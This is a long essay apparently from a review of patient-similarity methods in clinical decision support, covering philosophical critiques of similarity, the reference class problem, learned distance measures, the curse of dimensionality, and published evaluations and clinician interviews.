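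In response to the proposal to count only important properties, Goodman argues that importance changes with the situation. At an airport, a spectator may compare suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight and a passenger by owner. Two glasses of colourless liquid look more like each other than like a glass of red liquid. But if the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a drop of dye, a thirsty person will group the first and third together.

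Goodman went further and held that once someone has named the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Calling two patients similar in having a creatinine of 2.0 means only that both have a creatinine of 2.0. This is too strong for a ward, where no past patient matches on everything and the software needs some way to weigh a mismatch in age against one in lactate. But it does suggest a better label. "Patients aged 65 to 75 with a creatinine near 2.0" gives a doctor much more information than "similar patients" and takes about as long to read.

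Psychologists found that people's own judgements of similarity do not behave like distances. A distance is the same in both directions, but Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, found that similarity often is not. When he asked 69 Israeli students which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the same pairs of countries in opposite orders, and on average the less prominent country was more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. Tversky explained this by treating each thing as a set of features and weighing what two things share against what each has alone. One version of his model is

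$$S(a, b) = \frac{f(A \cap B)}{f(A \cap B) + \alpha f(A - B) + \beta f(B - A)}$$

A and B are the feature sets of a and b, and f measures the importance of a set of features. The weights α and β set how much the features found only in a and only in b, respectively, reduce the similarity. Suppose a query patient has three diagnoses, a past patient has the same three plus five more, and f counts the diagnoses in a set. With α = 1 and β = 0, the query patient's similarity to the past patient is 3/3, a perfect score, while the past patient's similarity to the query patient is 3/8. With both weights at 1, the formula becomes the Jaccard similarity, which is 3/8 in both directions.

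The perfect score may suit a doctor who wants to know whether a combination of diseases has come up before, but it would badly mislead one who wants a prognosis, because the five extra diagnoses might include a cancer that killed the past patient.

In *Similarity Measures* (1999), Simone Santini and Ramesh Jain applied Tversky's model to image search and extended it to features that can be present to a degree. Embeddings are still mostly compared by distance or cosine, which are symmetric. Kaushik and Thompson note in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces* that effects such as asymmetry have been hard to capture with these measures.

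Tversky also reported that how similar two things seem depends on what else is on the list. When students were asked which country was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary if the third option was Poland. If the third option was Norway, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. If this held for patients, how similar a retrieved patient seemed to a doctor would depend on which other patients were on the screen.

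That finding has not held up well. People who think Austria most resembles a Scandinavian country may split between Sweden and Norway when Norway joins the list, so Sweden loses votes without anyone seeing Austria differently. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with more people and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found an average effect of 4.75%. The effect disappeared when they asked people to rank all the options, which prevents vote-splitting. Their replication did not cover asymmetry, and Goodman's argument does not depend on either finding.

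Tversky also asked 40 people to list the features of 12 vehicles and 48 others to rate how similar the vehicles were. Scores built from the listed features correlated at 0.87 with the ratings. Reassuringly, people who share a tacit purpose agree fairly well about which things are similar. Problems arise when the purpose is unstated and people don't share it, as when a software designer chooses the features and a ward doctor reads the result.

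### The reference class problem

Turning neighbours into a risk estimate raises the same difficulty. The woman belongs to the group of 70-year-olds in hospital, the group with a creatinine of 2.0 and the group whose lactate is falling. Suppose 6% of the first group die, 15% of the second and 9% of the third. Philosophers call the question of which group's rate should be her probability of dying the reference class problem. According to *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), people in practice group the case with "similar" cases, work out how often the event happens in that group and assign that rate to the individual. A k-nearest-neighbours estimate does this, and the similarity measure determines which patients are in the group.

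A group defined by everything known about a patient would contain only her, and her outcome is not yet known. Any usable group must therefore ignore some of what makes her different, and a poor choice of what to ignore can lead to serious errors. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* links this problem to racial stereotyping, using the example of a woman at a club who mistook a man named Franklin for an attendant because he shared the attendants' race. A similarity measure that includes race can lead to the same sort of inference about a patient without anyone noticing.

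The problem is often raised as an objection to defining probability as a frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival accounts of probability face versions of it as well. In the philosophy of medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed treating the number as a degree of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the issue. A doctor who holds a 15% degree of belief that the woman will die must still have based that figure on something, probably other patients.

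*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there is no problem. It treats a probability as the output of a prediction method and requires only that the method be calibrated on the groups its user cares about. A method is calibrated on a group if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs, so that about 15% of the members given a 15% risk have the event. On this view, the 6%, 15% and 9% are all correct answers from different methods, and a hospital should pick the method that is calibrated on the patients for whom it makes decisions.

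That advice is good for a hospital choosing software but less helpful to the woman's doctor, because several methods can pass the same test and still disagree about her. Barreñada and colleagues measured how large such disagreements can be. They varied the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the training data, which gave 594 ways to build a model for telling whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They used each way to build 100 models, each trained on a random sample, and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. The largest training samples, of 10,000 patients, were synthetic data generated from real records.

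| With 10,000 training patients | Average range of one patient's estimated risk | Models that disagree with the majority about surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training sample varies | 4 percentage points | 1% |
| Method, definitions and hospital vary too | 39 percentage points | 11% |

The range leaves out the most extreme 5% of estimates, but for one patient it still covered nearly everything from 0% to 100%. Yet the models performed about equally well overall, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. Barreñada and colleagues did not vary the six features the models used, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

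They conclude that a model can improve decisions across a population even when its estimate for any one person is very uncertain. They studied prediction models, but a neighbour search involves most of the same choices, plus the choice of similarity measure.

### Fixing the purpose first

Goodman's demand that we say in what respect things are similar suggests choosing a definition of similarity based on what the neighbours are for. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues reached a similar view in *What Clinicians Want* (2019), after interviewing clinicians in intensive and emergency care. They write that the right definition depends on the model's task and on how the clinician wants to use the explanation. Some of the clinicians wanted to see what had been done for similar patients and how it turned out. Others pointed out that patients can reach the same outcome by very different trajectories.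 The woman's doctor might have three separate questions, each needing its own measure of similarity.

Suppose a doctor wants to know why a patient's kidneys are failing. The useful past patients resemble this one in the findings that separate one cause from another, such as how fast creatinine rose, what drugs the patient takes, urine results and whether the patient has lost fluid. Whether the past patients later died is almost irrelevant, and so is age, except where a cause is more common in older people. The similarity measure must leave out the diagnosis and anything that followed from it, or the search will only work for patients whose diagnosis is already known. The best list probably contains patients with different final diagnoses, so that the doctor can see what distinguished them.

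If the doctor wants to know whether she will die or need dialysis, similarity should depend less on the cause of her kidney failure and more on her physical reserves. Age, earlier kidney function, other illnesses and whether her lactate is rising or falling should all count. Someone whose kidneys failed for a different reason may be a good comparison if they were equally frail. Even then, past patients' outcomes depend on the treatment they received. If C's hospital started dialysis much earlier than hers does, C's outcome is a poor predictor of hers.

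Similarity is hardest to define when the doctor is choosing a treatment. If the doctor is deciding whether to give the patient a large volume of fluid, the relevant features are those that change whether fluid helps. Heart failure is one, because a weak heart may not cope with the extra volume. Suppose B recovered after receiving fluid but had a healthy heart. If the patient's heart is weak, B's recovery is little evidence of what fluid would do to her. The doctor also needs similar patients who did not receive fluid, and the similarity measure has to include the reasons earlier doctors gave it to some patients and not others. Without those reasons, the comparison suffers from confounding by indication, in which sicker patients get different treatment and the effects of their illness are mistaken for effects of the treatment.

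Fixing the purpose in this way rules out many bad measures but still leaves plenty of choice. Barreñada and colleagues' models all served one purpose, and they still disagreed. A busy doctor would also have to tell the software which question she is asking before it could search. If a system offers a single "similar patients" button, its designers have already chosen the question for her, usually by defining similarity around whatever outcome the prediction model was trained on.

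### Learning the measure from data

Designers can also let past records set the weights. This is called metric learning, and its simplest form replaces the weights with a table of numbers M:

$$d_M(x, z) = \sqrt{(x - z)^{\top} M \, (x - z)}$$

If the matrix M has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, they are ordinary feature weights. Off-diagonal entries let two features count jointly, so a high creatinine together with a high lactate can matter more than the two do separately. Neural networks extend the idea by learning an embedding in which plain distance works well.

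A common way to train such a measure uses triplets. The software takes a past patient, a second with the same outcome and a third with a different outcome, and adjusts the weights until the first patient is closer to the second than to the third. For example, a fourth past patient, D, was 72, had a creatinine of 1.9 and a lactate of 3.8, and died. On the scaled measure, D's squared distance is 0.84 from A, who also died, and only 0.12 from C, who survived. A measure of mortality should place D closer to A than to C. Almost all of the 0.84 comes from creatinine, and if the software can change only the weight on creatinine, it must cut that weight to about a tenth of its value. This also makes A the woman's nearest neighbour, at 1.05, with C second at 1.11.

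Real training uses thousands of triplets with conflicting effects, but the example shows how the outcome used for supervision shapes the measure. A measure trained to separate deaths from survivals learns to give little weight to kidney function if it does not help with that task, whereas one trained on the need for dialysis would learn to weight it heavily.

Goodman argued that similarity cannot tell us what to predict, because the future will resemble the past in countless ways. He suspected that our standards of similarity come from our habits of prediction. Outcome-supervised learning likewise starts with the prediction and derives similarity from it.

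A similarity measure fitted closely to mortality can make the explanation circular, because it can group patients by predicted risk alone, as the last layers of a neural network may. If the woman's predicted risk is 40%, her 100 nearest neighbours are then people with predicted risks near 40%, and if the model is calibrated, about 40 of them died. Her doctor sees "40% predicted risk, and 40 of the 100 most similar patients died" and may take the second figure as independent support for the first. It supports only the claim that the model is calibrated for people it scores at 40%, and gives no reason to think that she belongs among them. If the model had overlooked something important about her and scored her at 10%, the two figures would still match, with about 10 deaths among her 100 nearest neighbours.

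The circularity gets worse if the software learns the measure from the same records it later searches. A flexible network can place the patients who died close together because it was trained on those deaths. A new patient placed near them then seems to have neighbours with unusually similar outcomes. Designers can avoid this by learning the measure on one set of patients and retrieving neighbours from another.

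A learned measure should usually predict better than one that treats all features alike because, like every supervised model, it uses outcomes to determine which differences matter. But the problem is presenting its neighbours as a second opinion.

The measure can instead be trained on clinicians' judgements. The mathematics stays the same, but each triplet now records that a physician considered one past patient more like the query patient than another. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive similar patient retrieval for visual summary of patient outcomes*, built a system that updates its model as physicians compare pairs of patients on a screen, so the measure can differ between patients and diseases. They tested it with physicians in case studies on two sets of real records. Case studies can show that physicians are able to use the tool, but not that the patients it finds lead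 to better decisions.

Expert supervision removes the direct link between the similarity measure and the outcome, and may produce neighbours that clinicians recognise as comparable. However, a database of 10,000 patients contains about 50 million pairs, and a physician can judge only a tiny fraction of them. Expert judgments can also be circular. If a physician calls two patients alike because she expects them to do equally badly, the neighbours will confirm her expectations, including mistaken ones.

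Hospitals choosing among these approaches have little evidence to guide them. In *Clinical prediction with localized modeling using similarity-based cohorts*, Cohen, McCall-Junkin and Brunson (2024) describe the similarity measures proposed in case-based reasoning as "diverse, contested, and rarely systematically compared".

### When everyone is equally far away

If a designer includes many features to avoid leaving something out, the distances between patients become similar, and the nearest patient is hardly nearer than the average one. The table gives approximate distances from a typical patient to 10,000 others, assuming the features are unrelated and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

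| Number of features | Nearest patient | Average patient | Farthest patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 55 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 45 | 48 |

Each feature adds its own squared difference to the total that measures how far one patient is from another. Two patients can happen to match on all of a few features but not on all of a thousand, so with many features the differences average out and every patient ends up with nearly the same total. The total grows in proportion to the number of features, while its variation between patients grows only with the square root of that number.

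The more serious consequence is that unimportant features outweigh the important ones. Suppose that only two of the 55 features, creatinine and lactate, matter for the woman's outcome. A past patient who differs from her by two standard deviations on both is a very poor match, but those differences add only 8 to the squared distance. The other 53 features add about 106 on average, and that sum typically varies by about 18 from one past patient to the next. Whether a past patient appears on the screen then depends mostly on chance agreement in features that don't matter.

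The problem is less severe in real records than this calculation implies, because many features move together. Creatinine, urea and urine output all reflect kidney function, so 55 clinical measurements may behave like ten or fifteen independent ones. Learned measures help by giving irrelevant features less weight, and embeddings help by compressing many features into fewer numbers. Both require someone to specify the purpose of the search, since the outcome or the expert's judgement determines which features count as irrelevant.

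### Patients without neighbours

Even a well-chosen similarity measure can fail for an unusual patient. If a hospital has 100,000 past patients and requires exact matches on ten yes-or-no features, each of which splits the population in half, about 98 patients will match any given person. With twenty such features, the expected number is 0.1. Rare conditions make this worse because almost no other patients share them.

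A nearest-neighbour search always returns k patients, even when the closest available are not similar, so it hides a shortage of comparable patients. If the hospital has never treated a pregnant woman with a particular heart defect, a search for such a patient's three nearest neighbours will still return three people, perhaps a pregnant woman with a healthy heart and two men with the defect.

Extreme values cause a subtler error. If a patient's lactate is 15 and the highest values on record are around 11, every neighbour was less sick on that measure, and the share of them who died will probably understate the patient's risk. Localised models, the subject of Cohen and colleagues' review, partly correct this. The software fits a small statistical model to the neighbours instead of just counting their outcomes, and uses it to adjust for the remaining differences between them and the patient.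 It can estimate how risk rises with lactate and extend that trend to 15, but this assumes the trend continues above the highest recorded values.

A more cautious design sets a cut-off distance beyond which a past patient doesn't count as comparable. On the scaled measure, a cut-off of 1.2 would leave the 70-year-old woman with only C. On the measure that counts lactate four times, the same cut-off would leave her with nobody, since even B is 1.33 away. Each measure therefore needs its own cut-off. One way to set it is to measure the distance from each past patient to their nearest neighbour and choose the value that 95% of these distances fall within. About one patient in twenty would then get the message "no comparable patient".

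Distance alone is not enough, because a patient may have one close neighbour and nobody else nearby. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that software should withhold a prediction unless it rests on an effective sample of at least ten patients. The word "effective" matters when closer neighbours count more. If w_i is the weight of neighbour i, a standard formula for the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

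With ten neighbours, one of weight 1 and nine of weight 0.05, the result is about 2. The screen would show ten patients, but the estimate would depend mostly on one of them.

A result of "no comparable patient" is useful to a clinician because it signals that the accompanying prediction may also be based on few similar cases. The prediction isn't necessarily wrong, since a logistic regression can give a sensible risk for a combination of features absent from its training data if each feature raises the risk by about the same amount in everyone. The retrieved neighbours can't show whether that assumption holds for this combination, because the records contain no patients who have it.

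The message that no similar patients were found will appear more often for patients with rare diseases and for members of groups the hospital has seldom treated. Loosening the similarity cut-off for these patients would fill the screen with poor matches and hide the shortage. Pooling records from several hospitals would give them closer matches, but it would also mix in differences in how each hospital measures and treats its patients.

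## Tests of similarity measures on patient data

The easiest way to test a similarity measure is to run it on past patients whose outcomes researchers already know. They set some patients aside, search the rest for neighbours, and check those neighbours against recorded information, such as a later complication, a diagnosis or an expert's opinion of the match. A good result shows that the neighbours are informative about that outcome or label, but not that clinicians would accept them as comparable or make better decisions after seeing them.

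### A primary-care model in Singapore

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, used records from a public clinic in Singapore. They tried to predict which patients with diabetes, hypertension or high blood lipids, often more than one of these, would develop an eye, foot, kidney or major blood-vessel complication within five years. Fang and colleagues excluded people who already had such a complication, which left 10,059 patients, about a quarter of whom went on to develop one. They used 7,041 patients for training and 3,018 for testing.

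The software describes each patient by 69 numerical features, 58 of them about medication. Three clinicians agreed on a weight from 1 to 10 for every feature. Years with each condition got 10, age and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) got 5, and the dose of any single drug got 1. The software rescales each feature to between 0 and 1, applies the weights and finds the ten nearest patients by Euclidean distance. The predicted risk is the share of those ten who had a complication.

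| Method | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neighbours, clinicians' weights | 0.718 | 0.697 to 0.739 |
| Ten neighbours, equal weights | 0.688 | 0.667 to 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 0.695 | 0.672 to 0.718 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.764 | 0.744 to 0.784 |
| Support vector machine (a boundary with the widest margin between the two groups) | 0.766 | 0.746 to 0.785 |

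Fang and colleagues' model did a little better than logistic regression and clearly worse than the other two models, though they call it comparable to all of them. The linear support vector machine draws the same sort of straight boundary as logistic regression but scored 0.07 higher, so a better-fitted logistic regression would probably have beaten their model too.

The clinicians' weights appear to add 0.03. However, the paper reports the same 0.688, with the same interval, for a version with five neighbours, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from the larger k. The most heavily weighted features also understate how long some patients have had a condition. The records went back only to April 2009 and each patient's starting visit fell in the year to March 2015, so no recorded duration could exceed six years. Someone who had lived with diabetes for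 thirty years would look the same as someone diagnosed in 2009.

Fang and colleagues built the model into a prototype web application and tried it in a mock consultation. The patient was a 40-year-old man who had had diabetes for four years. His HbA1c was 10.0%, far above normal, despite two diabetes drugs. The doctor entered his details and got ten anonymous patient records, each marked green, orange or red by outcome. Four of the ten patients had developed a complication. The doctor then opened the timeline of another of the ten, a 59-year-old with an HbA1c of 10.1%, who had started long-acting insulin, increased the dose, reached good control and developed no complications. Based on this record, the doctor could recommend insulin to the man.

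The nineteen-year age gap results from the weights. If ages in the records span 80 years and time with a condition spans six, the age gap adds about 1.4 to the squared distance, while the one-year difference in time with diabetes adds about 2.8. The 59-year-old may still be a reasonable guide to whether insulin will lower the man's blood sugar, but is a poor guide to his long-term risk, because the man has decades more in which to develop complications.

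The choice of neighbour is a bigger problem. Fang and colleagues suggest that the doctor could instead pick someone who did badly, as a warning. The doctor can therefore use the same ten people to encourage or frighten the man, and neither example shows him how similar patients fared without insulin.

Fang and colleagues suggest that similar-patient models may need less scrutiny before use than other risk models, because they report what happened to similar patients rather than forecast what will happen to this one. That distinction is hard to maintain in a consultation, because a doctor quotes "four in ten" to tell a patient something about his own future. If the search has picked the wrong ten people, the figure misleads him as badly as any other wrong forecast.

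### Fitting a model to the neighbours

Cohen and colleagues reviewed 27 studies, published from 1997 to 2022, of localised models and closely related methods. They found that the methods had a confusing variety of names but followed a common procedure of measuring similarity, retrieving a group of past patients, fitting a model to the group and evaluating its predictions. Researchers can use outcomes to guide any of these steps, for instance by adjusting the size of the group until the predictions improve.

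The gains over ordinary models varied. In a 2015 study by Ng and colleagues of who would develop diabetes, a logistic regression fitted to all patients had an AUROC of 0.611. Separate regressions for each patient had AUROCs of 0.602 when fitted to randomly chosen past patients, 0.614 when fitted to the nearest by Euclidean distance, and 0.619 when fitted to the nearest by a learned measure. Similar patients were more useful than random ones, but they barely improved on using everybody. The benefit was larger in a 2022 study of acute kidney injury in hospital, where the AUROC rose from 0.684 with one model for all patients to 0.732 with models fitted to neighbours. In a third study, of who would join the waiting list for a kidney transplant, neighbours chosen without learned weights gave 0.904 and those chosen with them gave between 0.874 and 0.907. Logistic regression did better than every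 version, at 0.920.

Cohen and colleagues found that the methods that most clearly beat their rivals combined nearest neighbours with another technique, often a learned similarity measure. But researchers had mostly compared these methods with their own simpler predecessors or with common alternatives, so nobody can say which advanced design is best. Cohen and colleagues want researchers to test each complicated step against a simple substitute and to include the strongest current models in their comparisons. They found that most of the 27 studies claimed interpretability as an advantage but none measured it, and none reported a tool that had gone into successful clinical use.

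A more recent paper comes closer to the comparison they asked for. In *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity*, Kim and Dubin (2026) tested six measures on the same 10,000 simulated patients. Each patient had 20 features, ten of which affected the outcome. For every test patient, they fitted a logistic regression to the most similar 10% of the training patients. The results below are for a simulation in which about half the patients had the outcome.

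| Similarity measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.801 |
| Cosine, weighted by each feature's statistical significance | 0.873 |
| Cosine, all features equal | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for features that vary together | 0.909 |
| Cosine, only the features that a model selected | 0.932 |
| Cosine, selected features weighted by their strength | 0.942 |

The choice of measure mattered a great deal on the simulated data but much less with real patients. Kim and Dubin tried the three cosine measures that don't use statistical significance on an American intensive-care database, predicting death in hospital. On a score that rewards catching more deaths with fewer false alarms, the measures got 0.456, 0.461 and 0.465, each with an interval about 0.2 wide. A likely reason is that half of the simulated features were noise, so learning which ones to ignore helped.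 The intensive-care patients were described by age, sex, three vital signs over time and a severity score that doctors already use to predict death, so there was little to ignore.

In simulations where only about 10% of patients had the outcome, the strength-weighted measure ranked patients best, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for plain cosine. The larger gap matters if the screen shows predicted risk as a percentage.

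These results concern large groups of similar patients. On the intensive-care records, predictions were best when each model used the most similar 20% of past patients. A measure can select a useful fifth of a database and still rank three poor matches first, and those three are the ones a clinician would see.

### Whether different measures find the same people

Kim and Dubin report how well each measure predicts, but not how many neighbours the measures have in common. The calculation is easy:

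$$\text{overlap}(x) = \frac{|N_k(x) \cap N'_k(x)|}{k}$$

Overlap compares N_k(x) and N'_k(x), the k nearest patients to x under two different measures. For the 70-year-old woman with failing kidneys, the nearest neighbour under four measures was A, C, B and C respectively. Only one of the six pairs of measures gave the same neighbour, so the average overlap was one sixth.

Predictive scores can't replace this number. Suppose two measures each find ten neighbours for the man in the Singapore clinic, with no patient on both lists, and four in each list had complications. Both measures give him a 40% risk, and if they agreed like this for every patient, their AUROCs would be identical. The choice of measure wouldn't matter to a doctor who reads only the percentage, but one who reads the timelines would see entirely different people, and one list might include nobody who did well on insulin.

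Two similarity measures can correlate highly and still retrieve different patients. *OC-Distill* (2026), a model trained on intensive-care records, uses a simple measure of how far two patients' diagnoses share branches of the coding system. This measure correlates highly with three established measures of diagnosis similarity, but the correlation covers all pairs of patients, and most pairs are not much alike. If two measures rank 1,000 past patients identically, except that the second shuffles the top ten at random, their rank correlation is above 0.99999, but on average they share fewer than one of their top three patients.

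The nearest neighbours in the same model's embedding also had more similar diagnoses than random pairs did, for every number of neighbours tested. Beating random pairs is a weak test, particularly for a model trained using diagnosis similarity.

*Patient Similarity Computation for Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes software that first groups patients, then compares those in the same group on one measurement at a time. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time so that two patients on the same trajectory match even if one got worse more slowly. The software finds the nearest patient for each measurement and predicts the majority label among them. With ten measurements, there could be anywhere from one to ten different nearest patients. Showing clinicians that number would be a simple way to indicate how much the choice of measurement affects who counts as similar.

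### Similarity defined by citations

Privacy rules keep most hospital records out of public tests, and paying experts to compare thousands of patients is expensive. In *A large-scale dataset of patient summaries for retrieval-based clinical decision support systems*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by using published case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, usually because their cases were unusual. Their collection, PMC-Patients, contains 167,034 patient summaries. Two patients count as similar if one's report cites the other's or if both appear in the same report, which gives 293,316 similar pairs.

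As a check, experts judged more than 3,000 pairs on whether the patients had similar features, outcomes and exposures. Pairs with a citation link scored significantly higher than pairs without one. Zhao and colleagues then tested several search methods. Plain word matching was better than any single neural network at placing a linked patient near the top of the list, but networks trained on the collection found more of the linked patients in the first thousand results. A combination of the two did best, but only 7% of its top ten results were linked patients, or about 0.7 of the 2.7 that each test patient had on average.

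Those figures understate how good the searches are, because a retrieved patient counts as a mistake if neither report cites the other. No author knows all of the 155,000 candidates, so a very good match that nobody had noticed would lower the score.

Citations can also link patients who have little in common. Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026), in *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, used language models to identify why one report cited another. A report of an ectopic pituitary tumour cited one of testicular cancer because both discussed using ChatGPT to write case reports. They found at least one pair of matching scans in 39.7% of 121,831 linked pairs of patients. Some of the other pairs may still be similar patients whose reports show different kinds of image.

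Two reviewers checked 163 of the matched images and agreed that 90% showed the same type of scan, body region and abnormality. But two images can count as showing the same abnormality even if they differ in severity or in whether the problem came on suddenly, and the most common diagnosis label, "mass or lesion", covers both benign and malignant findings. An image search could therefore do well on this test and still give a doctor who is worried about cancer a benign mass for comparison.

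Case reports are safer to rely on for diagnosing a rare disease than for choosing a treatment. For a patient with a low platelet count, kidney disease and hearing loss, the top result of Zhao and colleagues' search was a patient with a mutation in the gene MYH9, which was also the cause in the query patient. The mutation affects roughly one person in 20,000 to 25,000, so a single hospital might never have seen a case. For a patient whose melanoma had progressed despite standard treatment, the search returned people who had tried the earlier drugs again. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that authors tend to publish successes, and see this as an advantage because it points doctors towards promising combinations. But this tendency also hides the patients for whom trying again failed, so a doctor who reads five such reports would probably overestimate the chance of success.

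### Experts judging the neighbours

A more direct test is to ask specialists how similar the retrieved cases are to the query. 김, 김 and colleagues (2021) did this in *Content-Based Image Retrieval of Chest CT with Convolutional Neural Network*, using software that searches for images by what they show. Their database held chest scans from 246 patients with one of three related lung diseases. A neural network measured how much of the lung showed each of six patterns, such as honeycombing, and the software retrieved the five closest scans for each of 60 queries. Radiologists rated 71.3% to 73.0% of the retrieved scans 4 ("same disease") or 5 ("almost identical") out of 5.

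The result looks a little less impressive because the database included another scan of each query patient, taken within two years. The search returned that scan in the top five for 49 of the 60 queries. If the radiologists rated all 49 at 4 or 5, about 66% to 68% of the scans of other people received those ratings.

Specialists can also disagree about the same scans. *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (Choe, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test on patients with obstructive lung disease, in which narrowed airways or damaged air sacs make it hard to breathe out. Two experienced radiologists rated five retrieved scans for each of 50 queries without knowing the software's ranking. One gave a 4 or 5 to 53.2% of the scans and the other to 76.4%. The average share rated 4 or 5 fell from 81% for the closest scan to 50% for the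 fifth, so the software's ranking roughly matched the radiologists' sense of resemblance. But in 20 of the 50 cases the closest scan was an earlier scan of the same patient, which accounts for some of the drop.

The radiologists in that study did not know the patients' ages, smoking histories or breathing-test results, which a doctor deciding on treatment would want before calling two patients comparable. Their ratings show that the scans looked alike, which is what the researchers wanted to know. Scans that look alike can still come from patients with different diseases. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* reports that retrieved lung scans scored an average of 4.37 out of 5 for visual similarity. In a separate test, the researchers divided cases into diseases of the lung's supporting tissue and everything else, then checked whether retrieved cases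 were in the same group as the query. On average, 94% were when the query had a disease of the supporting tissue, but only 64% were for other queries.

Researchers can use written notes to ask experts about one aspect of similarity at a time. *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes* (Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 ways of measuring similarity from the notes of 4,267 Czech breast-cancer patients. For each of ten patients, three cancer specialists scored how similar five others were, with separate scores for ten categories such as age, family history, tumour type and treatment. Zelina and colleagues then measured how closely each method's ordering of the five matched the specialists', on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

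The best methods averaged 0.31, which means they got roughly two out of three comparisons between patients right. One of them scored 0.62 for family history and for type of treatment, such as surgery or chemotherapy, but 0.05 for social history and 0.15 for age. The notes didn't mention age, so methods that used only the notes could not have matched patients on it.

Restricting the search to relevant passages improved scores for some questions and lowered them for others. For one method, the family history score rose from 0.21 to 0.39, while the tumour type score fell from 0.53 to 0.37. A hospital that picked the method with the best average score could therefore get worse results on the question its doctors ask most than another method would give.

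The specialists agreed poorly on social history, allergies and side effects, and Zelina and colleagues regard the scores for those categories as unreliable. They also warn that 50 pairs of patients are too few for firm conclusions. An early version of their software chose the five patients for each comparison, deliberately mixing similar and dissimilar ones. Telling these apart is easier than finding the three closest patients among thousands, where all the top candidates look plausible.

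## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

Most of the evidence on whether clinicians want to see similar patients at work comes from asking them. The Czech cancer specialists judged how alike two patients were, which doesn't show whether they would want to see either one while treating a third.

### Ten clinicians in Toronto

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in specialist training. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and centred on an imaginary tool. The intensive care clinicians considered a model that keeps updating the chance that a patient's heart will stop within the next few minutes, and that has just raised an alarm about a patient they were not worried about. The emergency clinicians considered a model that ranks arriving patients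 by urgency and has put someone who looks well in the high-risk group.

The researchers then asked about several kinds of explanation, including similar patients. They asked whether examples with a similar trajectory would help, what a similar case would look like, how the clinician would use it, and whether a similar outcome or a similar trajectory mattered more.

The clinicians thought being shown similar patients would help only with certain tasks. They saw value in knowing which cases a model had seen before if it was helping them find a diagnosis. The idea did not appeal to them in intensive care and the emergency department, where time is short. They were more interested in which features drove the prediction, how certain the model was, and what change in the patient had set off the alarm.

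The interviews are weaker evidence against showing similar patients than they may seem. None of the clinicians used a working display. Tonekaboni and colleagues report how many clinicians held some opinions (three intensive care clinicians and one emergency clinician asked about the variables behind a decision), but they give no count for this one, and none of the quotations in their appendix is about similar patients. Readers therefore can't tell whether all ten clinicians disliked the idea. The intensive care scenario also left only minutes to act, which is too little time to read about three other children while expecting a cardiac arrest. The doctor with the pneumonia patient has more time, because the warning is about the next 24 hours.

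Tonekaboni and colleagues chose clinicians who already knew something about machine learning, and judged ten interviews enough because no new themes were emerging. Stopping at that point is sensible for collecting the reasons clinicians give, but it doesn't show how common each reason is. Even if ten randomly chosen clinicians all agreed, about a quarter of their colleagues could still disagree.

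### The objection about time

Tonekaboni and colleagues write that when there is very little time to act, similar patients are uninformative, hard to use and a cause of overload. The argument is that clinicians must read about several past patients and compare each with the current one, whom they already know well, and that this adds to their mental load but seldom suggests an action.

Software finds the neighbours almost instantly, but the doctor needs time to read and compare them. The ward table holds only twelve measurements and three outcomes. With all 55 features it would hold 165 values, and the doctor might still have to open patient B's record. If this takes two minutes and she gets 20 warnings in a night, she spends 40 minutes reading. That is 40 minutes per changed decision if the comparison changes one decision, and eight minutes if it changes five.

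The interviews don't report reading time or how many decisions changed. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a 2025 comparison of three other kinds of explanation, timed two clinicians as they thought aloud. Both averaged 17 seconds on feature contributions and over 30 seconds on the slowest kind. Two clinicians are too few to establish a typical time, but their results show that the form of an explanation can nearly double the time it takes.

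Intensive care staff usually know why a patient is there, so Tonekaboni and colleagues advise against explanations that repeat it. This is a good objection to feature-contribution explanations, which may show a doctor that a patient is breathing fast when she has just counted his breaths. It is a weaker objection to showing similar patients, because she doesn't already know what happened to them.

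Clinicians may not know their own patient well. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, held group interviews with seven intensive care doctors and nurses in Bristol, England. One doctor said that after time away from the ward, it can be hard to work out a long-stay patient's current problem. A doctor covering the ward overnight may have the same difficulty. To help with this, the Bristol clinicians wanted a quick summary of that patient and did not ask to see other patients.

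They also stressed that clinicians notice things from the end of the bed that aren't in the computer. If the man looks much worse than his measurements suggest, a search based on those measurements will return patients who were probably less ill than he is. His doctor would be right to discount them, but working that out would have taken up her two minutes.

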